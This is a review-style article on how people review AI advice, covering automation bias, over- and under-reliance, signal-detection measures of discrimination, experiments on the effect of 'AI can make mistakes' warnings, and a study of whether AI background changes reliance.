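# Familiarity with AI tools and the human oversight of AI advice

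## What reviewing AI advice requires, and how it is measured

Human review of AI advice is a safeguard in which a person reads an AI system's recommendation, answer or draft and decides whether to accept, change or reject it. Hospitals and software firms use this safeguard every day, and the EU's AI Act relies on it for high-risk systems. Many AI products also warn in small print that the AI can make mistakes. How much this warning helps a reviewer depends on what she already knows and which part of the review she would otherwise get wrong.

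In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast finding looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a newly developed AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that on those 12, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The tool was not real and an error rate of 12 in 40 is high, so these figures should not be applied directly to a clinic. Still, wrong suggestions were enough to make radiologists who could read mammograms much less accurate.

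### Four steps, and a way to fail at each

To get one of those 12 cases right, a radiologist had to suspect that the suggestion might be wrong, check it against the image, find where the two disagreed, and enter a different grade. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, divide a chatbot user's work in much the same way. They distinguish skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification, and reliance (whether the answer still shapes the decision). They also point out that a person can attempt verification and miss the error, which makes finding the error a separate step.

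A failure at any of the four steps lets a wrong answer through, so someone has to watch the reviewer at work to tell which step failed. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides the best record of this kind, from a laboratory study of a machine far simpler than a chatbot. In the study, 56 engineering students learned to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, 42 of the students received a diagnosis from an automated aid, and the other 14 had to work out the fault alone. Students with the aid could check most diagnoses by clicking open two to four readings, such as a tank level or a flow rate, and had passed a test on how to do this. The researchers told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

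The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Despite the warning, 18 of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose.

Of the 18 students who sent the wrong repair order, seven had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the other 11 had opened all of them. The logs may help explain the mistake. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, while students who caught the error slowed down sharply once the readings stopped matching the diagnosis.

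Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students, to find out why complete checks had failed. This time they stopped the simulation right after the students decided whether to accept the wrong diagnosis, and asked them what they had seen. Of the eleven students who followed the aid, six had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had looked at all of them but could not report them correctly. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow on the screen had been much lower. The last student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

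Six of the eleven people failed at checking, four at finding and one at changing the decision. Eleven people are far too few to support any claim about proportions, and the study doesn't show how often chatbot users fail in each of these ways. But it does show that the failures are different in kind. It also suggests that the order of the steps is less fixed than it sounds. The students who looked at everything but noticed nothing were checking because they had been trained to, apparently without suspecting anything, and this kind of checking did not protect them.

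A more recent study, *EduPanel* (2026), separates the last two steps. It added planted errors, which are known mistakes inserted into AI advice on purpose to test or train a reviewer, to the ratings its AI system gave to videos of teaching. Experts marked their disagreement with 44% of the planted errors and, mistakenly, with 10% of the correct outputs. Larger errors were easier to catch, with experts catching 55% of those that were four points off on the rating scale and 29% of those that were two points off. The experts rarely revised their own ratings. This is not necessarily a failure, since an expert whose own rating was sound has no reason to change it when the AI is wrong. But it means that a score for spotting errors cannot replace a measure of the final decision.

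Changing the decision, the fourth step, takes control as well as understanding. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and intervening requires both the understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. A reviewer who has found the error but has no authority to overrule the system will fail at this step.

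### Over-reliance, under-reliance and their causes

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude, because people also rely on a system to save time or effort. A reviewer who thinks poorly of a tool may still accept its answer at the end of the workday because a proper check would take an hour.

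Automation bias, one of the tendencies behind over-reliance, means following a machine's output instead of checking carefully for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, as the 18 students did. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a real problem because they were relying on the machine to raise an alarm and it didn't. Complacency is narrower and means checking a system less because it has been reliable so far. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

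Most of these ideas come from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh wrote about complacency in operators who monitor an automated process, and in 1996 Mosier and Skitka described automation bias. In a 2001 study, pilots followed an aid's wrong advice about ice on the aircraft even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Algorithm aversion is a newer idea, named in a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey.

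These tendencies need opposite corrections. Reminding a complacent reviewer that the AI can fail is sensible, but the same reminder may lead a reviewer who already rejects too much advice to reject even more.

### Experience of what?

The plausible expectation that experienced people review AI advice better is ambiguous, because researchers use "experience" to mean at least three things. AI background is general knowledge of AI and general experience with it. Tool familiarity is experience with the system whose advice is under review. Task knowledge is the skill to do or judge the work without the AI.

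A person can have expertise in the subject, general knowledge of AI, or experience with a particular tool without having the other two. A senior radiologist may have read mammograms for thirty years without ever opening the new AI tool. A machine-learning engineer knows a good deal about how image classifiers go wrong but cannot read a mammogram. A junior doctor who has used the tool every day for months may know neither field deeply but may have noticed which images it tends to get wrong.

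Task knowledge, AI background and tool familiarity probably help at different steps. Blanchard and colleagues describe two routes to suspicion. In the first, the answer seems implausible, inconsistent, or in conflict with what the reader already knows. This route depends heavily on task knowledge. In the second, the reader knows that a certain type of content, such as citations or numerical claims, is more error-prone. She could have learned this from AI background or tool familiarity without knowing the subject. Task knowledge seems hard to replace for finding the actual mistake, unless the reviewer has a trustworthy source to compare with.

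According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organizations usually assign the role of reviewer either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Evidence about one group does not necessarily apply to the other.

Studies often measure one kind of experience and draw conclusions about another. The "very experienced" readers in the mammogram experiment were experienced with mammograms. The "system experience" in the title of the life-support study refers to practice with that one aid, including whether a student had seen it fail. Neither result is evidence about whether a general understanding of AI makes someone a better reviewer, though both could easily be cited to show that "experience reduces automation bias".

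In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people from an online panel judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with different kinds of AI help and others with none. AI recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before saying yes. People with more task knowledge were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not predict how much evidence they required. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to this shift as novices. However, their participants were lay people, as they acknowledge, and the task was a word puzzle, so the study is weak evidence about experts such as the forensic analysts the paper opens with.

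### From counting agreement to measuring discrimination

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people end up agreeing with the AI, but it doesn't distinguish people who followed the advice from people who already agreed with it. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice and count how often people switch. For numerical estimates, they use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between a person's first estimate and the AI's that the person closes after seeing the advice. Someone who guesses 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

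Even when people switch their answer after seeing AI advice, the switch is hard to interpret. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing a grade after seeing the AI's output. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, while others had trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. The first group had looked at the image again and the second may have just deferred, but a count of switches does not distinguish them. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies in a table and mark all of them as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. When a study that measures only reliance finds that a warning had no effect, it often cannot show whether people never became suspicious, became suspicious but did not check,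 or checked and found nothing.

All of these measures also have a simpler limitation, in that they track how far advice moves people but not whether it should have. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends fixing this by scoring right and wrong advice separately. Each reviewer then gets two scores, the share of right advice she accepts and the share of wrong advice she accepts.

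Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed to study the detection of AI errors with signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for yes-or-no judgments on uncertain evidence. The picture behind it is simple. Each answer strikes the reviewer as more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong answers look excellent and some right ones look odd. The reviewer accepts whatever lies above a certain line. That line is her acceptance threshold, and if she raises it she rejects more of everything. How far apart the two groups lie in her eyes is her discrimination, meaning how well she tells right advice from wrong whatever her general level of trust. The theory treats the two groups as bell curves of equal width and measures the distance between their peaks:

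d' = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 95% becomes about 1.64. A reviewer who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d' of zero, whether she accepts everything or rejects everything.

In an invented example, an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each one. An outcome is good if she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, and bad otherwise. (This is generous, since in practice a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer still has to come up with a better one.) At first she accepts 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, so the formula gives a d' of 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.12. She accepts 76 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, for a total of 82 good outcomes.

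Now she reads a warning that only raises her threshold, so that she accepts just half of the wrong answers. Her discrimination is still 1.12, so under the formula z must be 1.12 for the right answers, and her acceptance of them falls to about 87%. The last row of the table shows a different change, in which she still accepts 95% of right answers but has learned to recognize more of the wrong ones.

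| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Errors caught (of 20) | d' | Good outcomes (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 76 | 6 | 1.12 | 82 |
| Higher threshold only | about 69.5 | 10 | 1.12 | about 79.5 |
| Better discrimination | 76 | about 13 | 2.00 | about 89 |

The warned reviewer catches four more errors but does worse overall. Accepting all 100 answers without reading them would produce 80 good outcomes, slightly more than she achieves. An experimenter who counted only the errors caught would report that the warning worked.

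Whether raising the threshold helped depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The reviewer caught four more errors but rejected about 6.5 more right answers, so the trade is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a needless rejection. It is clearly worthwhile for a pharmacist reviewing AI-suggested doses, because a needless rejection means a few minutes with a reference book and a missed error may poison a patient. The trade also gets worse as the AI gets better. If 95 of the 100 answers were right, the original reviewer, who accepted 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, would have about 92 good outcomes, while a person who accepted everything would have 95.

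The example also explains why the wording of a warning could matter. A general warning is that the AI can be wrong, with no detail about where or when. It gives the reviewer no new way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so we would expect the result in the middle row unless the warning prompts her to look harder. Experiments on this have had mixed results. A targeted warning describes the kinds of case in which this AI tends to be wrong, and she could use that information to raise her d'.

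Real reviewers have had trouble with both quantities. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalyzed 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments about subjects including skin lesions, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. The studies were published between 2019 and 2024, so the AI systems are old. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgment, people on average adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. With these averages, the formula gives a d' of about 0.43, which is poor.

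The larger loss came from under-reliance. In 21% of all cases, the AI's advice was right and differed from the person's answer. People rejected about two-thirds of that advice, losing roughly 14 decisions in every 100. In another 13% of cases, the advice was wrong and differed from the person's answer. People accepted a fifth of it, losing fewer than 3 decisions in every 100. A warning that made these people warier of all AI advice would have pushed them in the wrong direction. In the hotel-review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so taking more of its advice would have helped a great deal, as Berger and colleagues note. These results don't show that under-reliance is the bigger problem everywhere. People who have already committed to an answer probably defend it, and someone who asks a chatbot a question often has no answer to defend.

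Values of d' from different studies are not directly comparable, either. The experts in *EduPanel* let 90% of correct outputs and 56% of planted errors stand, which gives a d' of about 1.13, almost exactly the invented reviewer's figure. But that calculation covers all the advice they saw, not only the advice they initially disagreed with. Benk and Miller use d' to measure how well people could tell whether a theme was present in the words, whatever the AI had recommended. They found no significant difference in overall accuracy between people with and without AI help. But people who saw the AI's recommendations had a lower threshold of evidence for declaring a theme present, and so made a different mix of errors, which a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed.

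A more serious limit is that the formula works only when advice is right or wrong as a whole and the tester knows which. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that much of what people now ask of language models does not meet these conditions. An answer may be partly right, a conversation may shape a decision over twenty turns, and career advice may have no agreed standard of correctness. A reviewer who keeps a draft's argument but deletes its one invented citation has neither accepted nor rejected the advice as a whole. For such work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest controlled studies with planted errors that measure how much of the AI's text remains in the final version and track whether people look anything up. The aim is to find out whether people rely more on the AI's output when it is correct.

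## What a warning about AI errors changes

Someone who reads "AI can make mistakes" beneath a chatbot's answer learns that the answer may be wrong. Because the same notice appears beneath every answer, it gives her no reason to doubt this one in particular. It also gives her nothing to compare the answer with and no idea what a mistake would look like. The notice can directly affect only the first of the four steps in a review, and what happens at the other three depends on what she does with her suspicion.

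The notice may not change what she does, perhaps because she already knew that AI makes mistakes or has forgotten the notice by the fifth answer. She may raise her acceptance threshold, like the warned reviewer in the 100-answer example. Or she may look at each answer more closely, which improves her discrimination if she can recognize mistakes.

### An aid that was always wrong about one kind of sample

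Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with a fictitious diagnostic AI. Participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease, Lyndsay Syndrome, in pictures of tissue samples. Each sample mixed dark and light cells, and the majority color determined the diagnosis. After a short practice round, participants classified 60 samples while a label above each picture showed the AI's recommendation, positive or negative. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 50 samples and wrong on 10. The 10 samples it got wrong all had 40% dark cells and 60% light in the first experiment, and the reverse in the other two. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

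This setting gave a warning about as good a chance of working as it could have. The evidence appeared directly below the advice, so a participant who doubted the AI could check it at a glance, without medical knowledge. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people who did this kind of task without AI in earlier work got between 0 and 6% of samples wrong.

The first experiment involved 175 university students. One group read at the start that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, a second read that 80% were correct, and a third read only that the system offered recommendations to help doctors. On the ten samples where the AI was wrong, the first group followed it 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%.

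The statistical evidence is weaker than those averages suggest. Vicente and Matute split the ten samples each student saw into the first five and the last five, and the students who had read "20% are wrong" differed significantly from the uninformed students only on the last five. Across all ten samples, the differences among the three groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.068; the usual threshold is 0.05). The arbitrary choice of whether dark or light cells stood for the disease affected errors more clearly than the warning did.

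The uninformed students followed more bad advice as the session went on, while the warned students followed about as much as they had at the start. If this pattern is real, the warning slowed the growth of complacency but did little to make students suspicious at the outset.

Vicente and Matute's data don't really support their conclusion that organizations should state an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. They base it on the finding that the group told the AI was "20% wrong" made fewer errors than the uninformed group, while the group told it was "80% correct" did not. But the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other. They also cite two studies by Kim and Song that compared the same pair of messages. In those studies, either figure made people less willing to accept the AI's recommendations than no figure did, and which one they saw made no difference.

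At the end, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was 16.7% of the time. The uninformed group came closest, with an average guess of 22.3%, but had followed the bad advice most often. Students who had read "20% are wrong" guessed 27.3%, and those who had read "80% are correct" guessed 35%. The uninformed students gave their estimates after seeing all 60 recommendations, so they may have known less about the error rate while they were still deciding. But it seems unlikely that they followed bad advice because nobody had told them the error rate, since knowing the rate doesn't tell a person which recommendations are wrong.

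### The same warning, twice

The second experiment used a message much more like the notices on real products. Vicente and Matute recruited 198 people online and told all of them that AI diagnostic systems can help reduce human error. About half also read that such systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. This general warning reduced errors both while participants had the AI's advice and after it was turned off. Warned participants followed the AI's wrong advice on about 17% of the samples where it was given, compared with about 30% for unwarned participants. Without the AI, the two groups made its mistake on about 14% and 28% of such samples.

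Afterwards, 93% of the warned participants and 82% of the unwarned ones said that they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations. So most people found out for themselves, within a session of about 14 minutes, that the AI could be wrong.

Vicente and Matute then repeated the experiment with 243 new people and the same warning, and the warning's effect almost disappeared. Warned participants followed the wrong advice on 32% of the samples in question and unwarned participants on 35%, a difference that was not significant. A third group read the warning but worked without the AI, and got only 4% of these samples wrong. So among people who had read the warning, those with the AI were about eight times as likely to get these samples wrong as those without it.

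The AI did help a little on the mirror-image samples, which had 40% dark cells. People working alone made errors on these 13% of the time, compared with 3 to 5% for people who had the AI's correct advice. Averaged over all 60 samples, though, the error rate from the published figures was about 3% for people working alone and between 6 and 7% for both groups with AI.

Vicente and Matute interpret the third experiment more hopefully, based on what happened after the AI was turned off. Unwarned participants kept making its mistake on 24% of the relevant samples, significantly more than the 6% among people who had never had the AI. Warned participants made it on 15%, which was not significantly more than the 6%. They take this as evidence that a warning stops people from picking up the AI's errors as a habit. The argument has the same gap as before, because the warned group's rate was lower than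 the unwarned group's, but not significantly so.

The warning's protection was also limited in the experiments where it seemed to work. During the phase without AI, participants saw a few samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. In the first two experiments, warned and unwarned participants were about equally likely to classify these samples as the AI would have.

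The same warning nearly halved errors in one experiment but did little in the next. The only change the paper describes for people with AI was added text about whether the AI was on or off. This text may have drawn attention away from the warning, but chance explains the difference at least as well. Pooling the averages from the two experiments gives error rates of about 24% for warned participants and 32% for unwarned ones. A modest benefit like this is a reasonable guess for this task, though a much smaller one would not be surprising.

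### Telling people to stay skeptical

People may need firmer instructions if a short statement does little. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested such instructions with 131 people in four small experiments, two in a laboratory and two online. In one task, participants sorted abstract shapes into two types by a rule they had to work out from examples. In the other, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were photographs or AI-generated. Everyone first sorted 216 images alone, then sorted them again in a second session with advice from a mock AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, got steadily worse in the middle of the session until fewer than half the answers were right, and then recovered.

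Before the second session, all participants learned that the AI had done very well in a validation test but could still make some errors. One group also read that these errors can be very obvious to humans, that human intuition is a useful indicator even when the errors are not obvious, and that participants should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Peters and Scharlau therefore tested the effect of a strong warning compared with a weak one. They did not test what happens when participants are told nothing about errors.

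The extra instruction made almost no difference. The skeptical group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, compared with 46% and 86% in the other group. When the AI contradicted a participant's own answer from the first session, both groups switched to right advice 74% of the time and to wrong advice 34 or 35% of the time. In a summary by TRR 318, the Paderborn research program that includes the study, Peters says that the instruction had "hardly any impact on the use of advice".

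Peters and Scharlau also compared how well each person sorted the images with and without the AI. Correct advice improved the skeptical group's sorting slightly less than the other group's, and their analysis makes this difference fairly credible. Wrong advice may have hurt the skeptical group's sorting a little less, but that difference was too uncertain to rely on. Only one of the four experiments favored the skeptical instruction.

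A skeptical participant could fall back on her own judgment, but in the first session that judgment was poor. The average d' for sorting the images alone was 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% correct for someone with no bias toward either answer. The AI was right about 80% of the time over the whole second session, including the period when it performed poorly. The advice to trust her intuition may have made her less accurate on some of the pictures. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2023 study by Miller and colleagues in which people systematically mistook AI-generated faces for real ones.

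### More discerning, or only warier?

The published averages from these experiments allow a rough estimate of discrimination between right and wrong advice, using the d' formula. For Vicente and Matute's experiments, the fairest figure for right advice comes from the mirror-image samples, in which the majority was just as narrow but the AI was right.

| Experiment | What people read | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | d' |
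|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, first | No error information | 29% | 95% | 2.2 |
| | "20% are wrong" | 13% | 93% | 2.6 |
| Vicente and Matute, second | No warning | 30% | 94% | 2.1 |
| | General warning | 17% | 94% | 2.5 |
| Vicente and Matute, third | No warning | 35% | 97% | 2.3 |
| | General warning | 32% | 95% | 2.1 |
| Peters and Scharlau | Errors may occur | 46% | 86% | 1.2 |
| | Be skeptical | 44% | 85% | 1.2 |

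These values of d' are crude because they come from group averages, and at the high end a point or two of rounding changes them considerably. The small drop in the third experiment, for example, comes entirely from the difference between 97% and 95%. The tasks also differ, so only comparisons within each experiment are very informative.

Even so, the results don't fit well with the idea that a general warning only raises the threshold for accepting advice. In the two experiments where a warning helped, participants rejected far more of the wrong advice but hardly any more of the right advice. In the other two, rejection rates barely changed.

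A better explanation may be that a warning makes people rely less on the AI's answer and more on their own. In the tissue task their own answer was nearly always right, so relying on it removed errors and added almost none. In the image tasks it was right about two times in three, so they had little to gain by relying on it. This would explain why Vicente and Matute found a benefit, at least some of the time, in a task that people could do well alone. But the explanation rests on a comparison between two laboratories that used different tasks, warnings and control groups. Neither study varied how well participants could judge for themselves while keeping the warning the same.

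Other experiments give clearer signs of a raised threshold. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic questions from the American law school admission test and on estimating quantities from pictures. One of their three interventions was a disclaimer about reliability that stayed on the screen. Blanchard and colleagues report that each intervention reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but that the interventions generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They conclude that such measures can shift reliance broadly without helping people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, participants also became more confident after deciding badly whether to rely on the model.

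In a study by Gaba and colleagues (2024), cited by Vicente and Matute, an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair. The warning affected their trust more than what they could see of the model's performance.

### From a warning to a better decision

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) measured participants' checking as well as their final choices. Participants selected job applicants using a dashboard on which an AI system summarized the applicants' data. One group received general information about the system, another read about possible system errors, and a third read about its own responsibility for the decision. The researchers also varied how condensed the data were.

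People who had read about system errors checked the applicants' information more intensively. People reminded of their responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. Across the experiment, those who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

Checking was only correlated with better choices, so these results don't show that the warning improved choices by increasing checking. Conscientious people may both check more and choose better, whatever they have read. The warned group also rated its own decisions higher, but that doesn't show the decisions were better. Vicente and Matute, who cite this study, write that information about errors might increase checking but that nobody has clearly shown it to protect people's decisions from wrong advice.

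The result on responsibility also fits poorly with older work. Kupfer and colleagues describe flight-simulator studies from 2000 in which making people responsible for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, reduced automation bias. Reading a line of text about responsibility may have less effect than having to answer for the outcome. In another of those studies, participants who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who got no such briefing and those who were only prompted to verify. That automation was far simpler than today's AI, but the finding suggests that people may benefit more from a warning about their own habits than from one about the machine's errors.

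Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) randomly assigned medical students who were using ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning to see either the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning or no warning. Blanchard and colleagues report that the warning made no significant difference to how far the students took the chatbot's diagnostic advice. This is the most direct evidence on the wording that millions of people see. The outcome was advice-taking, so the result doesn't show at which step the warning failed. But if the share of advice taken did not change, a general rise in the students' threshold for accepting advice is unlikely.

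Two other results fit this one. Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues (2024) in which showing users a disclaimer about a chatbot's limitations before the conversation did not change what they thought of its answers. Vicente and Matute cite one by Vered and colleagues (2023) in which participants followed an AI's wrong recommendations even though they had been told about its limitations and possible sources of error, and that they could change or contradict its advice.

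The timing of a disclaimer may matter. Peters and Scharlau note that a disclaimer reduced over-reliance in a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues of learners using a language model, and that it stayed in view throughout. Their own instruction appeared only at the start. A constant reminder might work better if complacency builds up over a session, as it seemed to in Vicente and Matute's first experiment. But the "20% are wrong" message in that experiment also appeared only at the start, and its effect showed up late. The disclaimer that Bo, Wan and Anderson tested was always on the screen, yet it didn't make people more discerning. No experiment here compares showing the same disclaimer once with showing it continuously.

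People also read warnings alongside other messages. Vicente and Matute's general warning followed a sentence on how AI can help reduce human error. Peters and Scharlau told even their skeptical group that the AI was very good at the task. This happens on a larger scale with commercial products because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the organization that posts the disclaimer is usually also advertising the system. A customer who has read that a tool is reliable or already vetted has some reason to treat the disclaimer as a formality.

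The best-known failures outside the laboratory involve lawyers. Courts in several countries have penalized lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI system had made up, and one public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by May 2026. Blanchard and colleagues take such cases as a sign that awareness and warnings may not be enough when checking is optional or laborious. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the database contains only the failures that somebody caught, and there is no matching count of lawyers who remembered the warning, checked their citations and removed the false ones.

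### Rating the truth and getting a task done

Blanchard and colleagues compared the evidence on warnings and other ways of prompting scrutiny, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They also suggest why results might depend on people's goals. Someone asking a company's chatbot about a reservation wants to sort out the reservation, and research on ordinary conversation suggests that people seldom question whether a cooperative partner is telling the truth unless something prompts them to. Asking study participants to rate whether statements are true already gives them that prompt.

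A warning might have a larger effect on people who are rating truth, because nothing else competes for their attention, or a smaller one, because the question has already made them wary.

The idea that warnings work better when people rate the truth of AI answers than when they use them is still a guess. None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review gives people the same errors and the same warning while changing only whether they rate the answers or use them. The results also don't consistently favor warnings for rating truth. Spearing and colleagues (2025) studied AI-generated misinformation and measured people's beliefs and their willingness to share it. Discrediting AI as a source in advance lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific false information they then read. Among people using answers to do a task, the notice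 failed for the medical students, but a warning sometimes helped Vicente and Matute's participants.

The idea that people catch errors more easily when the errors are visible has more support. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its explanation contained inconsistencies or when the answer came with sources. An explanation on its own made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. An inconsistency gives readers a reason to doubt an answer, and a source lets them check it. But the experiment didn't test warnings, so it can't show that a warning works better when an error is easy to see.

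Making an AI's errors easy to see isn't enough to stop people from following them. The AI's mistakes in the tissue task were plain to anyone who looked, but warned participants in the third experiment still followed about a third of them. Liu and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a language model's responses and recorded how 77 people used it to answer a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. One habit that distinguished the people who over-relied most was accepting misinformation despite hesitating over it. They already had the suspicion that a warning is supposed to create, but they lacked a next step.

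For this reason, Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in targeted warnings, though they describe the evidence for them as limited.

### Whether AI experience changes the effect

None of these experiments shows that general warnings fail inexperienced users in particular, because none compares a warning's effect on experienced and inexperienced users. Vicente and Matute report no analysis by participants' experience with AI. Peters and Scharlau asked participants how familiar they were with AI applications and with AI-supported image classification, but did not use the answers in their analysis. They also excluded current and former computer science students from the laboratory experiments because these students were less likely to believe that the mock AI was real. Kupfer and colleagues varied the information and the display, but not users' experience. In their account of the other studies,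 Blanchard and colleagues mention no test of whether experience changed a warning's effect, and they list prior experience among the individual differences that researchers have barely studied.

The closest result comes from Vered and colleagues, whose participants were more reluctant to accept the AI's advice if they had a negative impression of it from the start. But their attitude toward one system is weak evidence of what they knew about AI in general.

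Theory does not give a clear prediction either. An inexperienced user has the most to learn from being told that AI makes mistakes, so the warning might help her most. But a user who knows how these systems tend to go wrong can more easily turn a general warning into a specific check, such as looking up a citation. And someone who has seen the same notice under hundreds of answers may no longer read it. The uninformed students guessed the error rate well, which suggests that inexperienced users gain little from being told that AI makes mistakes, at least once they have worked with a system for a few minutes.

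To find out whether experience changes the effect of a warning, researchers would have to measure experience beforehand, randomly assign the warning at each level of experience, and compare its effect between levels. They would need many more participants than these experiments had, because they would be testing whether two effects differ, and in Vicente and Matute's third experiment even the difference between warned and unwarned people was too small to detect. They would also have to measure AI background and tool familiarity separately, since the two might change the response to a warning in different ways.

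## Whether people with more AI background judge AI advice better

Several studies test whether people who know more about AI and have used it more handle its advice better. Participants report their knowledge and past use of AI, and they receive AI advice that is sometimes wrong.

### From wary to over-reliant to discerning

The best-developed hypothesis is that reliance on AI first rises with AI background and then falls. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, proposed that people with no AI background are wary of AI and reject too much of its advice, while people with a little background rely on it too much because they know enough to feel that they understand AI but not enough to see its limits. They proposed that people with a lot of background rely on it about as much as its performance warrants. The idea comes from research on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in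 which people with shallow knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

If the curve is real, teaching people a little about AI could make them worse reviewers, at least for a while.

Horowitz and Kahn tested the idea in 2022 on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They first did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the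 recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also asked participants about AI and combined the answers into an index of AI background from 0 to 1. Familiarity, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, made up two-fifths of the index. Experience made up another two-fifths and covered programming, use of applications such as online translation, and whether people thought those applications used AI. Knowledge, measured with two quiz questions, made up the last fifth.

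The main outcome was how often people switched their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. With other characteristics held at their averages, the predicted rate was 20% for people with no AI background, rose to 25% in the middle of the scale, and fell to 16% at the top. This has the shape that the hypothesis predicts, but the differences are small, and the fall at the top is on weak ground. The fitted equation is

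log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × B − 1.547 × B²

where B is the background index and the constant stands for everything else in the model. (Log-odds are another way of writing a probability.) The squared term is tiny at first and then overtakes the other one, so the curve rises and then falls. It peaks at a B of 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. But three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so for most people the fitted curve only goes up. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22, which suggests that the location of the turning point depends a good deal on the method.

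The equation gives 16% only when B is 1, and nobody scored that high. The paper puts the highest score at 0.86 in one place and 0.90 in another. At either score, the equation predicts a switching rate of about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Few people scored near the top, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions completely right. The survey therefore contains a lot of evidence about people who know little or nothing about AI, but very little about experts.

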